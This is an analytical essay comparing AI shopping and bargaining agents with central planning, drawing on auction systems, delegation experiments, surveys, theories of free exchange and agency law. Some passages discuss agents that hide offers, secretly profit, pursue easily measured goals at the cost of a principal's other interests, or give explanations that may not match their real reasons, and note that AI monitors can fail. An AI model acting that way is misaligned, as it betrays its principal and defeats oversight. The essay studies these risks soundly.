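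Any resident could override the thermostat by pressing a button. Hammerstrom and colleagues think that this and the ease of taking part may be a key to recruiting enough households for such schemes. They may be right, but all the participants could override the controls, so the trial can't show how many would have refused to take part without that option. The trial also didn't test control of the appliances by the utility itself, which is the usual subject of opinion surveys.

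Of the participants, 58% named the five-minute price as their first choice of contract and only 10% named the fixed price, though the project had told them that the five-minute price would probably pay the most. The project wanted 200 homes but found only 112, despite newspaper advertisements, a radio interview and two town-hall meetings. Its strict requirements, such as broadband and electric water heating, explain some of the shortfall.

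Several residents complained when their heating warmed the house above their chosen temperature in the middle of winter nights. They had selected a setting that stored heat while electricity was cheap, and hadn't understood what it would do. The thermostats had followed the settings correctly, so a more accurate program would have overheated the houses too. The project advised these residents to choose a different setting.

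BPA's *A Compilation of Success Stories* describes a later demonstration that extended the approach to 11 utilities in five states. Utilities are still running pilots. From July to October 2025, ComEd, the electricity company that serves Chicago, tested thermostats and car chargers that responded to hourly prices (ComEd, 2026).

### What people kept and what they gave up

| | Choice System | Course Match | Olympic Peninsula |
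|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the budget? | Feeding America, by need | Wharton, almost equally within each year | The project, from past electricity use and type of contract |
| What do people state? | A bid for each truckload | Numbers for courses and pairs of courses | A temperature and a comfort setting |
| Who makes each purchase? | The director | The software | The thermostat |
| What prices can people see beforehand? | Those from past auctions | None for the coming allocation | The latest one, if they look |
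| How can they correct a mistake? | Bid differently next time, or sell surplus food | Change the numbers before the deadline, or change courses before term | Override the thermostat or change the setting |

Students and residents no longer had to watch prices and decide when to act, which was the most tedious part of buying. They could still say what they wanted and change the result, though a student who changes courses late may find that the good ones are full. Wharton's students seem to have lost little by handing over the bidding, since guessing prices was the part that had gone wrong. Residents had given the thermostat what would be called a bounded mandate if it were a shopping agent. They could lose track of the bounds they had agreed to, as the complaints about warm nights show, because the thermostat made thousands of small decisions that nobody reviewed.

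The three systems involved almost no bargaining. Some food banks agreed to share a truckload, but joint bids made up no more than 2% of winning bids. Students couldn't offer one another tokens for a seat, and thermostats didn't negotiate with neighboring houses. These systems therefore support the claim that software can bid well when people have stated what they want, but they don't show whether agents could settle a dispute over noise or a new building.

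Supporters of central planning can also cite these systems. Feeding America controls the donated food, Wharton controls the course seats, and both decide how much each participant can spend. Course Match then computes the whole allocation at once, which fits the argument that agents and a planner could reach the same result. It also gives Wharton information that a planner would want. Two courses may each have 60 students in 60 seats, but students' reports can show that 200 more would have taken one course if there had been room, and only 20 more the other. Prendergast describes the Choice System "not as a victory for markets per se" but as a flexible way to let people choose, with many small rules to keep it fair.

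### Why a household's agent has a harder job

An agent that runs a household's spending has to choose among far more things than truckloads, courses or degrees of warmth. It may have to weigh a cheaper flat against a longer commute, a trade-off that no list of comfort settings covers. Prendergast also points out that the Choice System works partly because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day and the food banks expect to keep bidding for years. A food bank that loses a load of cereal today can save its shares for the next one, but a family that loses the one suitable house near a grandparent may not get another chance.

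The software in these systems also follows fixed rules, so anyone with the formula can check whether a thermostat bid what it should have. A language model can understand a paragraph about a staircase, which a thermostat can't, but its choice may also depend on where a product appears on the page, and no one can detect that by checking a formula.

Trust in the operator also matters. Wharton earns nothing by giving a seat to one student rather than another, and Feeding America takes no commission on food. A company that offers free shopping agents may earn more when they choose one kettle over another, so its customers have less reason to accept the result without checking.

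Artificial money may be the hardest feature of these systems to copy. Because nobody can buy shares or tokens with dollars, Feeding America can favour poor areas and Wharton can treat classmates almost equally. Wharton's Course Match is the nearest working example of the equal-budget auction that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agents. But a household's agent has to spend the household's earnings, so even a perfect agent would bring income differences into every auction it entered.

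## Whether people would accept agents more readily than a planner

Wharton students rated a computer system that assigned their courses higher than the auction it replaced, and food-bank directors came to like bidding after years in a queue. But each group was comparing a new system with an old one that had annoyed them, and neither group tried the other's new system. Nobody seems to have offered the same people both a personal trading agent and an AI planner and asked which they would accept.

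A test of whether people accept agents more readily than a planner would have to make both arrangements deliver the same goods. Otherwise, people might choose the agent only because they expect better goods from it. They would also have to live under the arrangement they chose, because people often act differently from what they tell pollsters. The evidence so far is indirect and comes from people who let software negotiate for them, let an algorithm divide their earnings, or considered letting an electricity company turn down their heating.

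### Three kinds of help in a bargaining game

The most detailed experiment on delegating a negotiation did not include a planner. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that had agents haggle over homes and cars) studied 243 people who traded coloured chips online in groups of three. Players could value the same colour differently, and each knew only her own values. On her turn, a player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much value they gained.

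Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash language model. An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but couldn't stop it. The adviser had an approval mandate, while the delegate had a nearly open one for that turn. Players could decline help on any turn, and the other players couldn't see who was using it.

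| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it if they played again | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Share of offers for which players used it | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Change in the group's gain, in percentage points of the largest possible gain | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| p-value for that change, corrected for three comparisons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI help. The preference for the adviser over the delegate is far too large to be due to chance. One player who chose the adviser explained, "I still have full control."

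The evidence that delegation made groups richer is weaker. The paper's abstract describes the delegate's effect as significant, and its p-value was 0.033 before correction. But the study made three comparisons, which raises the chance of a lucky result, and after the standard correction the p-value is 0.10. The comparison groups, who had no AI, also came from an earlier study. They achieved 54% of the largest possible gain, which puts groups with the delegate at about 62%. Copies of the AI achieved only 59.5% when they played one another in a simulation, and people used the delegate for only half of their offers, so luck may have inflated the gain.

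Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between adviser and delegate to what they call a human filter, meaning that people often weakened the AI's suggestions. Trades that began with the AI's help still created more value than those people proposed alone. But people altered 29% of the adviser's offers, and shrank them more often than they enlarged them. Halving a good trade halves each side's gain. The coach had even less influence. Only 30% of players changed an offer after reading its comments, and they kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time. People playing alone tend to propose small, even swaps, such as one chip for one, which look fair but miss much of the possible gain.

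These edits seem to explain only a little of the difference. Players completed 158 trades with the adviser's help, with an average combined gain of 3.20, and 160 with the delegate, with an average of 3.29. The games differed much more in the trades people proposed without AI. Players completed 157 of these in the adviser games, with an average gain of 2.68, and 186 in the delegate games, with an average of 3.11. These trades account for nearly nine-tenths of the delegate's advantage over the adviser in total gains.

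The delegate's bold offers may have encouraged people to make better offers themselves, as Zhu and colleagues believe. But good bargainers may also have preferred to play by hand when the only help available was a delegate that would make the move for them. The adviser games had another disadvantage, because the model took more than ten of the 60 seconds players had for each offer, leaving them less time to think about its advice.

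The same doubt applies to the claim that delegates helped people who didn't use them. Players who never used the delegate for an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI, but the difference isn't statistically significant after correction (p = 0.16). These players had chosen to go without help, and they did slightly better than those who used the delegate, as one would expect if the best bargainers relied on themselves. Players also didn't know when an AI was making the offers they received, and might have been warier if they had.

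Players may have been cautious about the delegate partly because they doubted its skill, since the instructions didn't tell them that the AI bargained better than people usually do. Those who trusted AI more beforehand used all three kinds of help more often. A fourth version of the game could let players choose between their own delegate and a planner. The planner would be a central computer that learned everyone's values and divided the chips so that the group reached 100% of the possible gain.

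### What people pay to decide for themselves

People will give up money to keep control of a decision. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. To allow for overconfidence, they also asked participants how likely they thought each answer was to be right. Given those beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but participants did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control. For example, someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of being right and her partner has a 68% chance gives up about 12% of her expected winnings by betting on herself.

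Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured the same preference. Each participant could choose a project herself or let a partner choose, and she stated the minimum effort the partner would have to promise before she would give up the choice. Her answer gave the researchers two gambles that she considered equally good, one in which she kept the decision and one in which she gave it up. Later she put a cash value on each gamble with no decision attached. If she valued the gamble in which she had given up the decision at $11.70 and the one in which she had kept it at $10, the right to decide must have been worth $1.70 to her. On average, participants valued it at about 17% of what was at stake.

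If people value making their own decisions because they dislike being subject to somebody else, a planner should bother them more than an agent they have hired, but if they want to rely on themselves, both arrangements take that away. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that compared the desires for independence from others, power and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. This weakens the case that people would resent an agent less than a planner, although the partners in such experiments are strangers with no authority over the participant outside the laboratory.

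A small amount of control can be enough to make people accept an algorithm. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often refused to use it, even when it predicted better than they did. They called this algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they paid people for accurately predicting students' test scores. About a third of participants chose to use an algorithm when they had to take its predictions unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could move each prediction by up to ten points on a hundred-point scale. In another experiment, nearly as many people chose the algorithm when they could move its predictions by two points as when they could move them by ten. People who could adjust the predictions also predicted more accurately, because more of them used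 the algorithm.

This helps to explain why Zhu and colleagues' players liked an adviser whose offers they could change. It also suggests giving an agent's owner a short time to cancel each deal, as Amazon does with automatic purchases. A planner could use the same method by sending each household a monthly basket and letting it exchange a few items. If the test-score results carry over to shopping, the right to change two items in fifty might persuade many people to accept a basket they would otherwise reject.

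### Letting an algorithm divide the money

Experiments on allocation come closer to a planner. In *Ruled by Robots* (2024), the economists Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan had about 200 people in Britain and Germany earn money by doing tasks and choose whether another person or an algorithm would redistribute the earnings. More than 60% chose the algorithm, but participants later rated its decisions as less satisfying and less fair than a person's. Their ratings depended mostly on how much money they received and whether the division followed a recognizable principle of fairness, such as paying people according to what they had earned.

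An AI planner might therefore be easier to introduce than a human one but harder to keep popular. The participants couldn't choose to keep their earnings or bargain over them, so their answers don't show whether they wanted anyone to redistribute the money.

In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (2017), Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal compared an algorithm's decisions with those that groups reached through discussion. The groups used division methods that mathematicians have proved to be fair in a precise sense. In the first study, about a third of the participants thought the result was less than fair. Some found it hard to express their preferences as numbers, and the algorithm did not account for people who were happy to take less so that a friend could have more. In a second study, people judged the algorithm's decisions less fair than their own.

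This is evidence against a central computer, but it supports discussion more than it supports agents. An agent could miss a person's generosity in the same way. If she says she would take the smaller bedroom to please her flatmate, a language model can at least interpret this, which the numerical methods of 2017 could not.

People's views of AI in government vary widely. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans and 75% of Chinese respondents supported giving some parliamentary seats to an AI system, while 60% of Americans opposed it. The question was about making laws, not distributing goods, and most respondents had never used a capable chatbot.

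A more recent comparison, *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), suggests that such differences are partly political. It combined a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries with measures of how democratic each country is. People in more democratic countries were less willing to accept AI, even after the researchers adjusted for income, education and knowledge of AI. A score five points higher on a ten-point democracy index went with acceptance about 0.2 points lower on a seven-point scale. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that this correlation between countries may not be causal. The survey was also about AI in general, so a country whose people accept it readily might welcome both agents and planners.

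### When the power company controls the heating

Households face a version of the choice between prices and a planner when they buy electricity. When power is scarce, a company can raise the price and let households decide what to switch off. It can also offer them money or a cheaper tariff for the right to switch off some of their appliances itself.

Fell (2016), in *Taking Charge*, reported a survey of 2,002 people who pay energy bills in Great Britain. A contract that gave the company limited control over the heating was significantly more popular than tariffs with prices that varied by time of day, even though those tariffs left the decision to the customer. The limits were tight and customers could override the company, according to a 2015 article by Fell and colleagues on the same survey.

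The least popular option was a price that changed at short notice and that households had to respond to themselves. When equipment responded automatically, people found this kind of pricing as acceptable as a fixed daily timetable of prices. So something like a trading agent made a volatile market easier to accept, but limited central control was still more popular.

A household on a varying price has to pay attention or risk paying more for an evening's electricity, while one that gives the company control has nothing to do but risks a slightly cool living room. People thought most of the tariffs gave them good control over spending, but that mattered less to them than comfort, ease of use and likely savings. Fell also studied a trial in which heat pumps responded automatically to prices. Homes could overheat, as on the Olympic Peninsula, so residents needed a working override.

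Different groups of respondents considered different tariffs, so nobody in the survey compared the contracts side by side, and nobody experienced having their heating switched off. Actual sign-up is much lower. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) cites a 2016 review of 32 programmes in which companies control household appliances. On average, 9.4% of households took part, and the highest rate for any programme was 30.4%.

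Korting also gives an example in which a price and a planner produce the same result. Suppose an hour of air conditioning is worth $3 to a household and normally costs 75 cents. On one day in ten, power is short. Under one contract the company then switches the air conditioner off, and under the other it charges $3.35 for the hour, so the household switches it off itself. The room is equally warm and the bill equally low under both contracts, so by standard theory the household shouldn't care which one it has. If it prefers the contract with the higher price, it must value making the decision itself.

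To measure that value, Korting had people search for words in a puzzle, with a dollar for each word found. They had 30 seconds, and could pay for 30 more. In some rounds there was a chance, p, that they would lose the option of buying more time. They stated the highest flat fee they would pay to be certain of having the extra time instead of taking that risk. If c is the ordinary cost of the extra time and W is what the time is worth to someone, a person who cares only about average earnings should offer

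(1 − p)c + pW.

With the air-conditioning figures, that is 0.9 × $0.75 plus 0.1 × $3, or about 98 cents. Korting's participants offered on average 9% to 32% more than they should have, which here would mean $1.06 to $1.29. She checked that this wasn't simply because people exaggerate small risks. Only chance took the decision away from them, not a company or partner, so distrust can't explain the extra payment either.

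A preference for control may therefore be one reason why few people sign up, but a simpler one is that most people never get round to changing their electricity contract. Meredith Fowlie and colleagues, in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behaviour* (2021), studied an offer of time-varying prices to households in Sacramento. Only about 20% signed up when they had to ask for the new prices, but more than 90% stayed when the company enrolled them automatically. People tend to keep whichever arrangement is already in place, so a government that introduced either agents or a planner by default could easily mistake people's failure to opt out for approval.

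Fell's result is still the closest thing to a direct comparison, and it goes against the assumption that people will prefer a market with agents. But it applies to a narrow kind of planning, in which the company controlled one appliance within agreed limits and customers could leave the contract. An authority that assigned most goods would control far more of a household's life, and the household might be unable to leave.

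### What shoppers tell pollsters

Surveys of shoppers don't cover planners, but they show that people's willingness to use an agent falls sharply as it is allowed to do more. Gartner (2026), a research company, asked separately about letting AI narrow the options and letting it choose. Chain Store Age reports a survey in which the consulting firm Accenture distinguished between letting AI choose and letting it pay, and Practical Ecommerce reports one in which the pollster Ipsos asked about AI buying without approval. YouGov asked more generally how likely people were to let AI buy things for them. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a survey by Croud in which people could agree to let AI make some purchases but not others.

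| What the AI would do | Respondents | Share willing |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the choice of household supplies | 322 US consumers, January 2026 (Gartner) | 31% |
| Decide on the purchase, in a lower-stakes category | The same | 11% at most |
| Choose and buy a product without approval | 1,500 US adults, February 2026 (Ipsos) | 27% of those born 1997–2012, 4% of those born 1946–1980 |
| Make the final choice within set limits, before the customer pays | Consumers (Accenture) | 32% |
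| Shop and pay alone | The same | 9% |
| Make purchases on the person's behalf | 1,000 Americans (YouGov) | 42% very or somewhat likely |
| Buy something without approval of that transaction | Americans, reported August 2026 (Croud) | 69% |

Much of the range from 4% to 69% probably comes from the wording. Someone who would let an agent reorder toothpaste but nothing else could truthfully accept Croud's offer and still refuse to let an agent choose a product. Routine purchases attracted the most trust in Croud's survey. A yes to YouGov's question may also imply less delegation than it seems to. EMARKETER's *AI agents gain traction in ecommerce, driven by Gen Zers and millennials* reports that 28% of the likely users in a YouGov survey would want to approve every purchase, whatever the amount. They would be giving the agent an approval mandate, which many people wouldn't describe as letting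 AI buy things for them.

News reports can exaggerate the figures further. Newswav reports that almost half of UK consumers would trust AI to shop and pay for them, citing the payments company Adyen, but the 49% figure is for people aged 28 to 43. Several of these surveys come from companies that sell payment services, advertising or advice to retailers, and these companies have a reason to tell their customers that AI shopping is coming. Gartner advises businesses on technology, so its low figure is more surprising, but its sample was small.

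In practice, shoppers use AI mainly for advice. Newswav reports that 28% of UK shoppers use AI assistants, up from 12% a year earlier. Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026) found that 48% of online shoppers had used AI while researching their latest purchase, yet fewer than four in ten would give an agent access to their saved payment details. According to Chain Store Age's *Survey*, the media agency Horizon Media found that 82% of consumers had used AI to research or compare products. Far fewer use it to make purchases, if Salesforce's figure of 8% of US shoppers is roughly right.

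Shoppers thus resemble the players who preferred an adviser to a delegate. Their reluctance may fade with experience. In Accenture's survey, 31% said they would be more comfortable with agents that act alone after a successful low-risk purchase, provided they could override the agents and get redress if something went wrong. After agents traded for them in Anthropic's office market, 46% of participants said they would have paid for the service. But experience can also put people off. Horizon Media's respondents reported that 40% of automated purchases had gone badly.

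None of these figures measures whether people would let an agent negotiate for them. Someone who refuses to let an agent buy her toothpaste would presumably object at least as much to an authority choosing it for her, but no pollster seems to have asked people to compare the two.

### What could tip the choice

People value control over a decision more when the stakes are higher. In Korting's experiment, that value was roughly a fixed percentage of what the decision was worth, and Bartling and colleagues also found that it rose with the amount involved. At 10%, control over an $8 packet of washing powder would be worth 80 cents, which many people would happily give up to save a trip to the shop. Control over a $300,000 house would be worth $30,000. A percentage found with word puzzles may not hold for houses, but people do seem likely to want to make the final decision on large purchases,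 and an agent with an approval mandate lets them do so. For washing powder, they might find a reliable planner as acceptable as a reliable agent.

The right to override matters under both arrangements, but it is easier to preserve with agents. If Fell's customers override the company on a cold evening, they keep their heating at no extra cost, and the company has to find the power elsewhere. That works only while few people do it, because the scheme saves nothing if most customers override at once. When a household overrides an agent in a market, it pays the current price for what it takes, so the override can remain available to everyone. A planner would have to charge for overrides or ration them, which would take away some of what made the arrangement popular.

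Trust in whoever runs the system could favour either agents or a planner. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found low to middling trust in technology companies to manage AI well. Trust in governments was often not high either. In Horizon Media's survey, 76% of consumers thought a shopping agent should work for them, but only 27% believed it did. People who suspect their agent of taking commissions might prefer a public authority that has nothing to sell. If they also distrust the authority, an agent has the advantage that they can dismiss it.

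Acceptance probably depends most on whether there is enough to go round. When shops are full, a planner takes away choices that people already have and offers them little in return. In a shortage, many people think it unfair to sell to the highest bidder. In *On the Fairness of Pricing* (1993), the economists Bruno Frey and Werner Pommerehne asked households in Switzerland and Germany about such a case. On a hot day, 200 thirsty hikers want 100 bottles of water at a viewpoint. About 27% of respondents thought it fair to raise the price, while about 43% thought it fair for the local authority to hand out the bottles as it saw fit. About 76% thought it fair to serve people in the order they arrived, and about 14% thought it fair to draw lots.

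Agents that bid against one another for the last bottles would still raise the price, and faster. In this case people found even a human authority more acceptable than the market, and Chugunova and Luhan's results suggest that some people would rather have an algorithm than an official. People may also be glad to give up a decision that makes someone else go without. Bartling and colleagues found that people valued the right to decide less when their interests conflicted more with their partner's, and Korting suggests that they may not have wanted to be responsible for the partner's loss.

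People who object to bidding in a shortage may mind the bidding less than the fact that some bidders have more money than others. The food-bank directors who came to like bidding were spending shares that Feeding America gives out according to need.

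## Whether delegated trade is still free exchange

Giving every bidder the same budget would answer the complaint that some have more money, but it would not settle whether people trade freely when agents bid for them. An agent doesn't change who owns what, but it makes some of the decisions about whom to trade with and what terms to accept. Whether the trade is still free depends on whether ownership, choice of partner or consent to the terms matters most, and philosophers and economists disagree about that.

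Take Leila, who hasn't played her piano for three years. She tells her agent to sell things she no longer uses and get good prices. The agent sells the piano to a dealer for $900, more than she expected, and turns down her neighbour, who offered $600 because his daughter wants to learn to play. Leila finds out about both offers when the dealer's van arrives.

### Four accounts of free exchange

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argues that an exchange is free if both sides are entitled to what they hand over and neither uses force or fraud. Having few alternatives doesn't make it unfree, as long as the people who narrowed those alternatives acted within their rights. Nozick imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who agree on which men and women are the most desirable. The most popular pair marry, then the next, and so on. The last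 woman and man would each have preferred somebody else, but if they marry, they do so voluntarily. On this account, Leila's sale is free if it fell within what she agreed to.

In *Markets and Freedoms* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen judges markets by the freedom they give people. He distinguishes people's opportunity to get what they value from the process by which they get it, which includes making their own decisions. Under textbook assumptions, he argues, a competitive market is efficient in opportunities, meaning that nobody could have better ones without somebody else having worse, though it may distribute them very unequally. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he imagines a dictator who makes all economic decisions and delivers exactly the goods that a market would have delivered. Sen thinks something would still be missing, because people would no longer decide where to work or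 what to buy. Like Buchanan's objection to planning, this counts against even a perfect agent, because the person it trades for would make fewer of the decisions.

In *The community of advantage* (2019), an overview of his 2018 book, the economist Robert Sugden defends markets without assuming that people have settled wants. Behavioural economists have found that preferences shift with context, and some conclude that regulators should steer people towards what they would want if they thought clearly. Sugden replies that nobody has a clear-thinking inner self for a regulator to consult. He values markets because they offer "opportunities for whatever voluntary transactions people might want to make". On his account, who decided to sell the piano matters less than whether Leila could have kept it, or sold it to the neighbour, if she had found that she wanted to.

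The philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's unchecked power. In *Freedom in the Market* (2006), he argues that ordinary trade is compatible with this kind of freedom, since an offer that a person can refuse doesn't by itself put her in anyone's power. His earlier article *Capability and Freedom* (2001) explains how others can act for a person without making her less free. It uses Sen's example of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment they think would help, because she would not have wanted it. Her preference decides what happens, so the doctors respect her freedom even though she isn't choosing.

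Pettit adds that the patient is free only if she gets what she wants because she wants it, and could have got the alternative if she had wanted that instead. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. The result also mustn't depend on goodwill that somebody could withdraw at any time, or a servant could become free by learning to flatter his master.

### Three mandates, four verdicts

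| What makes exchange free | Approval mandate | Bounded mandate | Open mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and ownership (Nozick) | Free | Free | Free, if she knew what she was handing over |
| Having options and deciding (Sen) | Free, if she sees real alternatives | She keeps her options and decides the limits | She may keep her options but makes few decisions |
| Opportunity for any want (Sugden) | Free, if she can also look elsewhere | Free, if she can change the limits when her wants change | Free only if she can step in before the deal closes or trade for herself |
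| No unchecked power (Pettit) | Free, unless the provider controls what she sees | Free within limits that the provider can't alter | Free only if the provider has to follow her wants and she can dismiss it |

Approval mandates best preserve free exchange because the principal can refuse each deal. But if the agent had shown Leila only the dealer's $900 offer, she could have approved the sale without knowing that the neighbour wanted the piano. Nozick would object only if hiding the neighbour's offer amounted to fraud. Sen and Sugden would say she had lost an opportunity. Pettit would also ask whether the provider was free to hide offers whenever it suited the provider.

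The case would be different if Leila had given the agent a bounded mandate, such as to sell the piano for at least $700. She would then have ruled out the neighbour's offer herself and left the agent to find a buyer. The danger is that she starts playing again in May while the March instruction is still in force. This matters most on Sugden's account, under which what she wanted in March has no authority over what she wants in May.

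The accounts differ most on the open mandate that Leila actually gave. If she would have chosen the dealer's $900, the agent did well, and only on Sen's account did she definitely lose something, because she never made the decision herself. If she would have preferred to hear the piano through the wall, the higher price was the worse deal, and the agent deprived her of an opportunity that mattered to her. Nozick could still call that sale free.

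Economists also disagree about whether people lose anything by not making the decision themselves. *Neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* sides with Sen, arguing that the process of choosing is part of being the author of one's own life. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call Sugden's emphasis on opportunity a step in the right direction but insufficient. They draw on self-determination theory, which treats a sense of autonomy as a basic psychological need. In a reply to critics, Sugden maintains that opportunity takes priority over both welfare and people's perception of their own agency. His position has an advantage here, because a principal whose agent represents her badly may still feel fully in control. But it makes it hard to explain what would be wrong with an agent that handled someone's whole economic life and left her a manual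 override she never used.

Krier gives an example that divides the accounts differently. A health insurer offers a discount on the monthly premium to customers who let their agents discourage them from buying sugary products. Krier regards this as voluntary, and Nozick would agree. On Sugden's account, a customer who later wants a cola still has the opportunity to buy one if she only has to ignore a warning, but if the agent blocks the sale, her earlier decision has taken that opportunity away. On Pettit's account, the customer would remain in charge if the insurer published the list of sugary products and fixed the discount, but an insurer that could change the list at will would have power over her shopping.

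### What the law treats as the principal's own act

Courts have long needed rules for when a deal made by one person binds another. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies these rules to AI, relying mainly on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the case law.

An agent binds its principal when it acts within its authority. Since instructions are never complete, the Restatement requires an agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. An instruction to trade "things I no longer use" could cover a piano that Leila hasn't touched for three years. But if the piano was her grandmother's, and the agent had read the emails about her grandmother's funeral, a court might expect the agent to have asked Leila first.

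Leila may also have to honour a sale she had forbidden. If she has let the agent sell furniture to the same dealer for months, he can reasonably assume that it is allowed to sell him the piano too. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it protects the buyer, who cannot know what she told the agent in private.

If the agent exceeded its authority and the dealer can't rely on its appearing to have authority, Leila can still ratify the sale, which means adopting it afterwards. Keeping the $900 would usually count as ratification. She has to accept the whole deal or none of it, and she generally isn't bound if she didn't know the important facts, such as a commission the dealer paid to her agent's provider. Ratification gives the principal, after the sale, some of the control she would have had under an approval mandate, provided somebody tells her what happened.

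A principal can nearly always revoke an agent's authority, even if she promised not to, though she may then owe compensation. People who haven't heard about the revocation may still be able to hold her to deals the agent makes afterward. The agent therefore has to stop trading once its authority is revoked, and the businesses it deals with need a way to check that its authority is still valid.

The duty of loyalty covers what the principal's instructions leave out. The agent must not secretly profit from her business, help the other side or use her confidential information for anyone else. Without this duty, as Kolt explains, the principal would have to write instructions against every way an agent might exploit her. An open mandate would be reckless without it, because such a mandate leaves most things unspecified.

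These rules were made for people and organizations, and the law often treats software as a tool instead. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets two programs form a contract even if no person has seen the terms. The appeals court in Amazon's case against Perplexity described the shopping assistant as the customer's tool, which helped the assistant reach the shop. But similar reasoning could make everything the assistant buys the customer's own purchase, and a tool doesn't owe anyone loyalty. Krier hopes for a "fiduciary extension of yourself", but the law distinguishes a fiduciary, which is a separate party with strict duties, from an extension of oneself, which has none.

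The law can hold Leila to a sale she never saw, and even to one she had forbidden, so the fact that a deal legally binds her is weak evidence that she made it freely.

### Where the comparison with human agents breaks down

Principals usually control human agents by paying them well for good results, watching what they do and suing them when they misbehave. Kolt argues that each of these methods may work badly on AI. An estate agent who earns a share of the price has a reason to seek a high one, but money doesn't necessarily motivate software. Programming it to seek money for itself would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence, which better incentives wouldn't fix. An agent may reach an easily measured goal, such as a high price for a piano, while neglecting one that is hard to measure, such as staying on good terms with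 a neighbour.

Incentives may still work on the agent's provider, which does care about money. If the provider has to compensate Leila for disloyal deals, it has a reason to build a loyal agent, even if the software itself does not respond to incentives.

Monitoring an agent is difficult because people often hire one for a skill they lack, and an AI agent can act faster than anyone can follow. Kolt considers using other AI systems as monitors, but notes that they can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor. An agent also has a legal duty to tell its principal any important facts it knows, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what a language model knows, or whether its explanation of a choice matches the real cause.

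AI agents can also pass work on to copies of themselves, other programs or paid human workers. A human agent may usually appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach her. If Leila's agent hires a pricing service that hires a negotiating service, she has agreed at most to her own agent, and the companies behind the two services may never have heard of her.

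Kolt discusses a remedy that presumes an AI agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user. Leila would then not have to prove that the dealer's offer won for a bad reason. The remedy's value depends on the explanation being true, so an auditor would have to check the explanation against the agent's behaviour.

### Is choosing an agent enough?

The defence that deciding to use an agent is itself an autonomous choice also applies to Leila's open mandate. She could have sold the piano herself. Allowing her to delegate only small decisions would restrict her freedom in order to protect it.

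Pettit's article gives a good argument for this view. He wrote it in reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of human life, in which people live well only if they are always actively choosing. Pettit argues that a person can control what happens without deciding it. Others may even guess what she wants, as long as they would lose the job for guessing badly. He calls this virtual control, because her preferences don't guide each decision but would lead to a change if the results stopped suiting her. On this view, a person who leaves a choice such as which washing powder to buy to others for ten years can be as free as if she had made it herself.

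Virtual control fails if the principal can't tell when the results have stopped suiting her. Participants in Anthropic's office market rated deals by a weaker agent as just as fair as deals by a stronger one. If customers can't see what they are losing, the threat of dismissal gives a provider no reason to serve them better.

It also weakens as the permission gets older. Someone who lets an agent run her household at 25 may have a child, a disability or different politics at 35, and the agent can account for these changes only if she has told it about them or it has guessed them. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who fears that forgotten agents could become like space junk that stays in orbit. An expiry date would help, because if the mandate lapsed every year unless she renewed it, the agent would lose its authority when she forgot about it.

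A right to leave is worth less if leaving is expensive. Suppose that moving to a new agent would cost Leila $120 in fees, time and early mistakes, and that she expects to use an agent for another 24 months. Her present provider can then give her deals that are up to $5 a month worse than a rival's before it pays her to switch. In general, if leaving costs C and she expects to stay for N months, the provider's room to exploit her is about

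C/N

a month, and it is larger if she doesn't notice the difference. This gives a rough measure of the unchecked power that concerns Pettit. Making her preferences portable reduces C, so it increases her freedom even if she never moves.

Nozick's account sets no such limit. He says that a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. Mill had argued the opposite in *On Liberty*, on the ground that freedom can't include the freedom to give up one's freedom. Leila doesn't give up her freedom by granting a mandate she can cancel with one sentence. Mill's argument is therefore a reason to forbid contracts that make open mandates hard to cancel, but not to ban the mandates themselves.

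### When refusing an agent costs too much

The choice to delegate is also less free if people can no longer manage without an agent. Sellers might offer their best prices only to agents, because software is cheaper to deal with or because agents, unlike people, compare every shop. Someone who shopped for herself would then pay more for the same goods.

For Nozick, someone who gives in and gets an agent does so voluntarily, like the last man or woman to marry, because other people chose agents and sellers responded without anyone violating her rights. Sen points out in *The Moral Standing of the Market* that most people would perish without access to markets, since they don't produce what they need to survive. That makes refusing to trade a poor safeguard. A person can refuse to buy any particular kettle, but she needs groceries, and if only agents can buy them at a price she can afford, she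 needs an agent too.

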